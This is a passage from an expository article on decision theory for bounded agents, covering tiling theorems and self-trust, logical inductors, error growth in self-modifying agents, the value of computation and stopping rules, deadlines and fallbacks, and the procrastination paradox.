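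6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, she is already certain that she will choose this way, so the supposition adds nothing. What remains is the value of her best order when she leaves Friday's choice open.

Her best ordinary order is therefore worth at least as much as the contract. The argument works for any contract. The steps after step 3 don't refer to which delivery she will choose, so the argument also works for an agent that can't predict its later self, as the Vingean principle requires.

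When an assumption fails, a restriction can be worth having. If the rail company offers a discount of 1 for booking early, the rail contract is worth 11 and Fine-Grained Fairness fails. Action Coordination fails in the last section's problem with the red and green buttons. An agent that expects its other press to be red will find red best by itself, so it would gain by fixing the other press to green.

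### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

Faith in Joint Argmax is easy to satisfy with four combinations. But if the manager had a thousand suppliers and routes, she would have to do most of the work of choosing the best combination just to find out what it was worth. The assumption would still require her estimate of "whatever is in the best combination" to be at least as high as that value. Demski and colleagues concede that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

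Suppose that on Monday the manager hasn't yet compared the deliveries, but is certain that she will do so correctly on Friday. Her current estimates are those in the table, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the comparison will favour road. If she values a large order sent by road at 4 even when she supposes that the comparison favours road, then leaving the choice open has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The contract for rail is worth 10, so she prefers it by 0.6.

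She might instead reason that the comparison would favour road only if road were better than it now seems. Supposing that the comparison does favour road, she should value road more highly, and the contract may lose its advantage. Reflection and total trust describe this kind of trust in a later judgement. Theorem 3 assumes that the agent has this trust for this choice, but doesn't explain why she should.

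An overconfident agent also satisfies the assumption. If the manager expected 12 from Friday's choice, although no combination is worth more than 10, she would see no reason to sign the contract. She would leave her later self free, as the theorem predicts, but her confidence would be mistaken.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues mention a framework by Paul Christiano and others that allows such self-reference without contradiction, but no computer could implement it.

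### Trust that a logical inductor can learn

A logical inductor can learn some of this trust. Sam Eisenstat proved a tiling result for one, and Diffractor wrote it up and explained its limits. The agent chooses 0 or 1 each day. It knows the formula that determines its payoff from the entire sequence of its actions, and actions in the distant future matter less and less. In the limit, the agent expects to gain nothing by handing its next few choices to another program, even when the payoffs are rescaled so that the stakes don't shrink towards zero.

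The argument starts with the last day on which the other program would choose. On that day, the later self would pick the action with the highest estimated payoff, so by its own estimate, its choice would be at least as good as the program's. A logical inductor's present estimates approach its expected later ones, so the agent comes to expect today that the later self's choice will be at least as good. Repeating the argument extends this result to any fixed number of days.

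Eisenstat's main assumption resembles Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent's estimate of "I take whatever action I choose" has to approach its estimate of the best particular action, even if the other program made some of the recent choices. This can fail when picking an action makes that action turn out badly. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* gives the example of matching pennies against a powerful predictor. The agent always loses, but it can see that the other side would have won. It may therefore value heads and tails at 0.5 each while expecting 0 from whichever it picks.

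Eisenstat's result covers only programs whose actions the agent can work out efficiently in advance. That excludes any program that responds to the agent's later credences, which the agent can't know yet. The agent learns to trust itself over rivals it can already predict, so the result doesn't help it judge a rival that can out-think it.

The agent also can't rely on its later self's estimates when that self has forgotten something. Suppose the agent considers letting another program make its choices for a week, and its later self won't remember the first day. That self will assume it made the first day's choice in its usual way, so its estimates will be about a different week from the one the agent is considering.

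The agent also can't extend this trust to a period that keeps growing. Its trust in each step is only approximate, and the errors can add up as the number of steps increases. Diffractor compares the agent to a swimmer whose destination is an island that keeps receding. The swimmer may know that anyone who keeps swimming will arrive, but still stay ashore for fear of giving up on one of the many strokes.

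*Probabilistic Tiling* tries to avoid long chains by looking only one step ahead. The agent doesn't have to predict the other program today, as long as its later self can work out what that program would do when the time comes. The later self can then copy the action and keep its own way of deciding. The post's example is a world that rewards the agent for doing the "hamster dance". An agent unsure of the steps might want to become a program that knows them, but if it can work out the program's next move, it can make that move itself.

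The post calls its proof unsatisfactory because the proof relies on exact equalities that a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. A commenter questioned the proof's assumption about trusting later estimates, and the author became less sure of it during the discussion. The argument fails if the later self sometimes experiments instead of taking the action that looks best. But if the agent never experiments, its estimates for actions it doesn't take can become meaningless.

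### Replacing faith with experience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes that an agent could learn to meet the assumptions of Theorem 3. The note cites a manuscript from September 2025. It names no author and gives no sign of peer review, so its proofs need independent checking.

The note's first result is that the shortfall in Faith in Joint Argmax limits how much a restriction can help. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, a restriction can be better than the best ordinary act by at most $\varepsilon$. In the manager's case, the shortfall and her gain from the contract for rail were both 0.6.

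The agent then faces the same pair of choices repeatedly and learns from its rewards, as described by the theory of bounded inductive rationality. Under the note's assumptions, the average shortfall tends to zero, as do the average errors in coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its own procedure. The average advantage of restricting itself therefore disappears too.

But the average shortfall can be small even if the shortfall is large on some days. If it were 1 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 otherwise, the average by day 1,024 would be only about 0.01. On any of the exceptional days, the agent might still prefer to restrict itself, and if the restriction were permanent, choosing it once would bind the agent on every later day.

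The coordination step needs a further condition. One version of the result assumes that the probabilities of the agent's responses in one situation don't depend on its response in the other, and that the same ordinary act is best now whatever the agent does later. Another version drops the independence assumption and requires only that the act the agent actually takes now is at least as good as any ordinary alternative, whatever the agent does later.

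The manager meets neither condition, because a large order is best with rail but a small one is best with road. An agent can check the second condition for itself, but if it considers only arrangements that meet that condition, it may overlook a better one that doesn't.

In a third version, the agent commits itself to exploring by trying every combination of ordinary choices infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. This version requires the reward from each combination to vary around a fixed average, but assumes nothing about which combinations are better. Like any method that relies on a track record, it doesn't suit a decision that comes only once or could be ruinous. The commitment also restricts the later self, which has to try combinations that it expects to be worse.

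### How small errors can grow

An agent that can rewrite itself at every step has more opportunities to go wrong. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) models an agent that chooses, at each step, an act and the policy it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later steps by multiplying the utility of step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so its total discounted utility is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

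Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues (2016) had found that the ability to self-modify does no harm to an agent that always chooses perfectly. Tětek and colleagues allow the agent's expected total to fall short of the best possible by up to $\varepsilon$, as judged from the start. They prove that the expected loss, judged from step $t$ onwards, can be as large as about

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

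A loss of $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. The agent stays within its allowance as long as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. It can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the most the agent can lose from step $t$ onwards.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can get at most 10. The limit on its loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21 and 2.4 at step 31. By step 45, the agent could lose everything it might still have gained, by acting perfectly for 44 steps and then switching to a policy that yields nothing. Measured from the first step, that loss is only 0.097, which is within the limit of 0.1.

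The loss in this example grows because the agent gives little weight to step 45 when it begins, not because its mistakes cause further mistakes. A fixed policy could also work well for 44 steps and then stop working. The paper's contrast with agents that can't modify themselves therefore depends on assuming that those agents stay close to optimal in every later situation, not just at the start.

Imperfect knowledge doesn't make the possible loss grow over time in the same way. An agent that chooses perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01 can lose at most 0.2 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65. That is more than the first agent could lose at step 21, but the limit stays the same however long the agent runs. Such an agent has no reason to adopt a policy that looks worse according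 to its nearly correct knowledge.

All these figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. The researchers also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody outside corrects it.

### Choosing a restriction in practice

An agent can usually leave a later choice open if its later self will remember what it needs to know, can do anything a restriction would make it do, and will face the same payoffs with or without the restriction. If the later self also chooses well, it can follow the restricted course when that is best and do something else otherwise. An agent should therefore restrict its later self only to solve a specific problem, and a less restrictive remedy may be enough, such as a written plan when two choices have to fit together.

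When the agent doubts its later judgement, it has to compare the likely mistakes with the value of what it might learn. Suppose the manager places a large order and expects to choose the worse delivery method 10% of the time. There is also a 20% chance of a rail strike, which would reduce the value of rail delivery from 10 to 2. Road delivery would still be worth 4. The table compares her choices on Monday.

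| Monday's arrangement | Value without a strike | Value in a strike | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice free | 9.4 | 3.8 | 8.28 |
| Fix rail whatever happens | 10 | 2 | 8.40 |
| Fix rail only if there is no strike | 10 | 3.8 | 8.76 |

The best arrangement commits her in advance to one response to one observation, the only kind of restriction Theorem 3 covers. It prevents mistakes in the case she can already judge and leaves her free in the other. If she could only commit to rail whatever she observes or not commit at all, she should leave the choice free as long as she expects to make a mistake less than about 7.7% of the time.

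Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will eventually help people decide when to trust an AI system's decisions, and help explain when such a system would be content to let people modify it. They think the theorems are still far from offering much practical advice on either. An AI system could satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax by overestimating its own choices, so its trust in its later self would not be enough for the people relying on it, who would need their own evidence that those choices are good.

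Permanent restrictions need the strongest justification. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences. A restriction that expires lets the agent compare its results with and without the restriction. In that comparison, the agent should give losses from the restricted period their full weight. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 at step 45 counted for less than 0.1 at the start.

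## How long to wait, and what to do if the answer comes too late

The manager who left Friday's delivery open knew that she would choose on Friday, but an agent waiting for a calculation often has no set date for choosing. Although it can always think a little longer, the offer may lapse before the answer arrives.

### The value of a computation

In 1968, I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose what to search by how much each search is likely to improve its move, on average. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed a general theory along these lines, including in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the final choice if the agent does the computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The agent should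 stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

In the bet on the program, accepting now was worth 2, and waiting for a check that is right 90% of the time was worth 5. If the delay reduces the payoff by 1, waiting is still better than accepting now by 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the agent should wait.

That calculation is easy because there is only one check. With many possible computations, the agent would have to work out the best way to continue after every possible result, which may be harder than the original problem.

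### Looking one step ahead

A common shortcut is to treat each computation as if it were the last. The agent compares acting now with doing one more computation and then acting.

Looking only one step ahead can make the agent stop too early. Suppose that instead of the 90% check, the agent can buy any number of independent checks on the program, each right 60% of the time and each costing 0.1. A "no" from the first check would lower the agent's credence from 0.6 to 0.5, where accepting and declining are equally good. One check therefore can't improve the choice, so an agent that looks one step ahead accepts the bet at once. But two "no" results would lower its credence to 0.4, and it would then do better by declining.

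| Rule | Average number of checks | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Look one step ahead (accept at once) | 0 | 2.00 |
| Run one check, and a second only if the first returns "no" | 1.48 | 2.33 |
| Continue until the credence is above 0.8 or below 0.2 | 12.4 | 3.11 |

The last rule is the best possible one at this price.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, the best rule does too, so the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late. They also show that stopping is right if the one-step rule would stop now and in every situation that further computing could lead to. The bet fails this condition because after one "no", a second check would be worth 1 and cost only 0.1.

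Hay and colleagues also limit how long the best rule runs on average. Let $N$ be the number of computations it performs, $c$ the cost of each, $U_i$ what option $i$ will turn out to be worth, and $\mu_i$ the agent's present estimate of it. Then

$$E[N] \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\Big(E\big[\max_i U_i\big] - \max_i \mu_i\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the value of perfect information. In the bet, an agent that knew the answer would expect 6, 4 more than it expects from accepting now. Since the best rule can't do worse than acting at once, it can't spend more than 4 on checks on average, which is enough for 40 checks.

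There is still no limit on how long a particular run can last. Two checks in a row cancel each other out with probability 0.48, leaving the agent where it was, with the same reason to continue. It may spend more than 4 on a single bet. Continuing is reasonable even then, because the agent can't recover what it has already spent and the next check is worth its price.

In other problems, there is a firm limit on how many simulations are worth running. Suppose the agent can take a sure payoff $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, or choose an option that pays 1 with an unknown frequency and 0 otherwise. It initially considers every frequency equally likely, and it can simulate the option at a cost of $c$ each time. As results accumulate, each new one moves its estimate of the frequency less, and after $n$ simulations, another can raise the expected payoff by at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$. Once this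 bound falls to $c$, the one-step rule stops then and in every later situation, so the best rule never runs more than $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations. With a sure payoff of 0.5 and a cost of 0.01, the limit is 22.

The one-step assumption can work well in practice, although Russell and Wefald show in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that it is untenable in general. Their Othello program relied on it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

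Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. It evaluates sequences of many computations, but each sequence can be about only one option. In simulations with 25 options, it did much better than the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

An agent that spends longer on one decision often has less time for other things. Hay and colleagues tested a program for the board game Go that stopped simulating games once another simulation seemed to be worth too little, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard method.

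### When longer thinking makes the answer worse

Hay and colleagues assume that the agent updates correctly on each result, so its only reason to stop is that further thinking uses up resources. Recent studies have found another reason in language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *When More Thinking Hurts* that extra reasoning helps less as the reasoning gets longer, and that longer reasoning is associated with models abandoning correct answers. Stopping at a moderate length saved a lot of computing at a similar accuracy, but the best length depended on the problem's difficulty.

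*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes the same pattern in tests with and without images. The errors more often came from drifting logic or from reinterpreting an image than from bad arithmetic. Simply having a model write less did not make it less likely to lose a right answer. Stopping at the best moment would bring large gains, but they are an upper limit for any practical rule, which has to choose the moment without knowing the right answer.

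One response is to let the stopping point depend on how the reasoning is going. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) derives the rule that a reasoner should stop at step $t$, in state $m$, exactly when

$$V_t^{\text{stop}}(m) \ge V_t^{\text{cont}}(m),$$

where the left side is the value of answering now and the right side is the value of taking another step and then continuing in the best way, including the cost of the step. A fixed number of steps can't match this rule if the value of another step varies from case to case. The result is sound, but it leaves the reasoner with Russell and Wefald's difficulty of estimating the right side.

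*Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) replaces that estimate with an easier measurement of how uncertain the model's answer would be if it stopped reasoning now. The method tracks this uncertainty as the model reasons and stops the reasoning once it settles. This saves computation when a model keeps producing the same answer. But settled uncertainty doesn't show that the answer is right, and the rule could stop too early, as the one-step rule did, on a problem where nothing changes until several steps are combined.

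*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) separates problems by what limits the reasoner's thinking. The reasoner may incur a penalty for each computation, have a fixed budget, or have to continue until it can certify its answer. A deadline is most harmful to a reasoner that must certify its answer, because it can't settle for a good guess.

### When the deadline may pass first

Suppose again that waiting for the 90% check costs 1, and that with probability $p$ the result arrives after the offer has lapsed. The agent pays the cost either way. If a missed deadline pays nothing, deferring is better than accepting now when

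$$5(1-p) - 1 > 2,$$

so $1-p$ must be above 0.6, and $p$ must be below 0.4.

If the agent can arrange to accept the bet when no result has arrived in time, a miss is worth 2 instead of 0. Deferring is then better when

$$5(1-p) + 2p - 1 > 2.$$

The left side simplifies to $4 - 3p$, so $p$ must be below 2/3. At $p = 0.5$, accepting now is worth 2, while deferring is worth 1.5 without this arrangement and 2.5 with it.

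In general, let $A$ be the value of acting now, $D$ the value of deferring if the answer arrives in time, $F$ the value of the fallback, and $c$ the cost of waiting. If $D$ is greater than $F$, the agent should defer when

$$p < \frac{D - A - c}{D - F}.$$

The agent has to estimate $p$ from how long similar calculations have taken, because there is no general method for determining whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

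The agent should also ask whether a late answer is itself evidence. Suppose half the answers come late and false claims tend to take longer, so that the agent's credence should be 0.7 if the answer will arrive on time and 0.5 if it will not. An answer on time is worth 6, and accepting by default when the answer is late is worth 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, the same as accepting now, so the apparent advantage of 0.5 disappears. If late answers lowered the credence below 0.5, the agent should decline by default.

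### Choosing a fallback

Accepting by default suits decisions where one option already looks good enough and the agent can arrange for it to happen even if the later self is still calculating. A standing instruction to a broker would work, but a resolution to stop in time would not, because it relies on the later self to stop calculating.

When nobody can carry out a default, the agent may be able to take a reversible step now. Suppose it can accept the bet today and cancel for a fee of 1 if the check returns "no", which happens 42% of the time. Deferring in this way is worth

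$$(1-p)(5 - 0.42) + 2p - 1,$$

which is more than 2 when $p$ is below about 0.61. At $p = 0.5$ it is worth 2.29, so the agent should pay up to 0.29 more for terms that let it cancel.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about land in 1974. Developing a natural area may be irreversible, while preserving it leaves the owner free to develop it later. If the owner will learn more about the benefits, comparing only today's expected benefits favours development too much, because it leaves out the value of being able to act on what the owner learns. A reversible step is best when mistakes are serious and easy to undo. It has no special value if the agent will learn nothing that could change its mind.

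A partial result can be better than either of these fallbacks. Suppose the check produces an interim result that is right 70% of the time. Accepting the bet only if that result is "yes" is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3. The agent would recover the whole cost of waiting even if the final result never arrived in time, so it should defer at any $p$ below 1. If the interim result were right only 60% of the time, using it would be worth 2, the same as accepting by default.

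| If the final result is late, the agent | Defer when $p$ is below |
|---|---|
| gets nothing | 0.40 |
| keeps a bet it could have cancelled for a fee of 1 | 0.61 |
| accepts by default | 0.67 |
| follows an interim result that is right 70% of the time | 1 |

The agent should decide how to use the interim result well before the deadline, much as policy selection fixes early how the agent will use its later credences. A simple rule such as "accept unless the latest result is no" leaves little to work out at the last minute. Falling back on the interim result works best when the reasoning improves steadily. It is less useful for calculations such as a long proof, which may yield nothing until the last line, or for a reasoner that tends to abandon correct answers.

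The agent could also defer only part of the decision, but splitting the bet itself doesn't help. If $p$ is 0.3 and a miss pays nothing, deferring the whole bet is worth 2.5 and accepting it now is worth 2. Accepting half now and deferring the rest is worth only 1 + 1.75 − 1 = 1.75, because the check still costs 1 but benefits only half the bet.

Leaving part of a decision for later makes sense when only some of it is urgent. A company that has to book a conference hall this week can choose the hall now and leave the programme to a later meeting. Splitting a decision can also make sense when losing everything would be much worse than losing half, as with someone's savings.

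The fallback can change which question is worth investigating. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The agent can find out what either is worth, but each investigation subtracts 0.2 from its total. If its only other option is worth 0, it should investigate the first, because the second is already the best choice on present evidence and learning its exact value wouldn't change that. If it also has a sure option worth 1, it should start with the second, because it can switch to the sure option if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25.

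### Deciding how long to decide

All these rules take some thought to apply, and an agent with limited time has to decide how much thought to give them, which also takes thought. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes a passage in which Savage asked whether decision theory could account for the effort of thinking without falling into paradox.

Each new way of reducing uncertainty about a decision is another option to be uncertain about. Lipman gives the example of someone who can take either \$100 or a payment that is \$200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. If they don't know whether the number is prime, they could try to compute it. They may not know whether their calculator can handle the number, so they could buy a book of algorithms, but they may also be unsure which book to buy.

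Lipman asks whether a list of options can be complete, meaning that it includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. Building the list one level at a time, where each level contains only questions about the levels below, may not complete it even after infinitely many levels. A procedure that did one computation from every level would not appear at any of them. Lipman proves that continuing the construction far enough beyond this first infinite sequence always produces a complete list.

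The agent doesn't have to go through this sequence. The economist modelling the agent constructs it, and can then assume that the agent picks the option that looks best to it. If a deadline limits the number of steps, an ordinary infinite sequence is enough, as long as each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels.

Lipman's proof shows that a model of limited rationality can assume, without contradiction, that the agent chooses the procedure it considers best. It doesn't establish that the agent's view of its options is accurate, or how many hours the agent should think. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin questions whether optimizing is enough to make an agent rational, and discusses this regress as one of three test cases.

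In practice, the agent can put an upper bound on what planning could gain. Horvitz and Breese (1990) point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that time spent planning the reasoning is no longer available for carrying out the solution. In the bet with the 60% checks, the crude rule of running at most two checks was worth 2.33 and the best rule 3.11. If looking for a better rule reduces the value of the bet as quickly as running checks does, the search should take no longer than seven checks would. An agent that doesn't know the best rule can still use the value of perfect information, which is 4 in this bet, as a ceiling on the value of all its thinking, including thinking about how to think.

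*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) offers a way to stop planning before the plan is complete. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices and chance events that may follow from each act. To evaluate a complete tree, the agent starts from the final outcomes and works backwards. In most real problems the tree is too large for this, so Hammond has the agent replace some branches with estimates of their value.

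In the bet, the agent might know that waiting would let it run more checks, consult a colleague or renegotiate the stakes, without being able to list every combination. It could cut the decision tree at "wait", estimate the value of that branch at 3.5, and compare this with 2 for accepting now. Hammond proves that the standard arguments for maximizing expected utility still apply to a tree containing such estimates, but the quality of the choice depends on the quality of the estimate. Chess programs such as Deep Fritz and Stockfish used this method successfully, but they can test their estimates over many games, which someone making a single large decision cannot do.

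Hammond also allows the tree to grow in ways that the agent could not have foreseen, and warns that an agent who ignores this possibility will keep switching abruptly from one model of the problem to the next. Building on work by Tjalling Koopmans and David Kreps on the preference for flexibility, Hammond recommends estimating what each branch will turn out to have been worth, using whatever evidence and time the agent has. A branch that leaves more options open may therefore deserve a higher estimate, even if the agent can't yet name a use for them.

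### When every self relies on the next

An agent can put a sound value on waiting each day and still never act. In the procrastination paradox, an agent that lives forever has a button. It gets 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. Each day, it presses unless it can prove that a later self will.

1. Today's self knows that tomorrow's self will follow the same rule.
2. Tomorrow's self will therefore either press the button or have a proof that a still later self will.
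3. Today's self trusts tomorrow's proofs, so it concludes that a later self will press the button whatever happens today.
4. It leaves the button alone.

Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. If an agent trusts its successors enough to leave a decision to them, every successor can pass it on for the same reason.

Yudkowsky (2013) describes a theorem behind the paradox, due to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. Take an endless series of theories that all include the usual axioms of arithmetic, and suppose each proves that the next is sound. Then none of them can be true of the ordinary whole numbers, only of number systems with extra, infinitely large numbers. In such a system, "the agent presses the button on day $n$" can be true, but only when $n$ is one of the extra numbers, so that day never comes.

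A penalty for waiting removes this circularity. Let $V$ be the value each self assigns to leaving the button to the next. If waiting is free and every self waits, the only requirement is that $V = V$, so the belief that $V$ is 1 supports itself. If each day's delay subtracts $c$, then $V$ would have to equal $V - c$, which is impossible. This is also why the best rule in the model of Hay and colleagues is certain to stop eventually. Each computation carries a penalty and the payoffs are bounded, so a rule with any chance of computing forever would have an infinitely negative expected value.

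Discounting works in this example too. If the payoff loses 1% of its value each day, pressing today is worth 1 and waiting until tomorrow is worth at most 0.99. A 1% chance that the next self will be unable to press has the same effect.

These remedies can fail if the reward grows with delay. Suppose pressing on day $t$ is worth $1 - (1/2)^t$. Without a penalty for delay, waiting one more day is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. With a penalty of 0.01 a day, the agent should press on day 6. But if pressing on day $t$ is worth $t$, the same penalty won't stop the agent from waiting, because each day's delay adds 1. A 10% daily discount would stop the agent by day 10. If the reward instead grew by 20% a day, that discount would fail too, because each day's delay would still raise the discounted value by 8%.

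A fixed deadline prevents endless delay in all these cases, because the last self has no later self to rely on. In the original problem, earlier selves can then correctly leave the button to the last self, though they lose everything if that self fails. The agent must not be able to keep extending the deadline, because the problem is again endless if each self can add another day.

Some agents can avoid the paradox without a deadline. According to *Vingean Reflection*, one design for an agent that trusts its successors, Marcello's Waterfall, puts off its goal forever, but two others, the Consistency Waterfall and Parametric Polymorphism, do not. An agent that uses Parametric Polymorphism trusts an exact copy of itself on only some of its goals. A reader of the post argued that in any good solution, for every decision, some particular version of the agent must have actually done the checking.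 Similarly, an agent can safely save time by adopting the decision of another copy of itself only if the chain leads back to a copy that worked out the answer.
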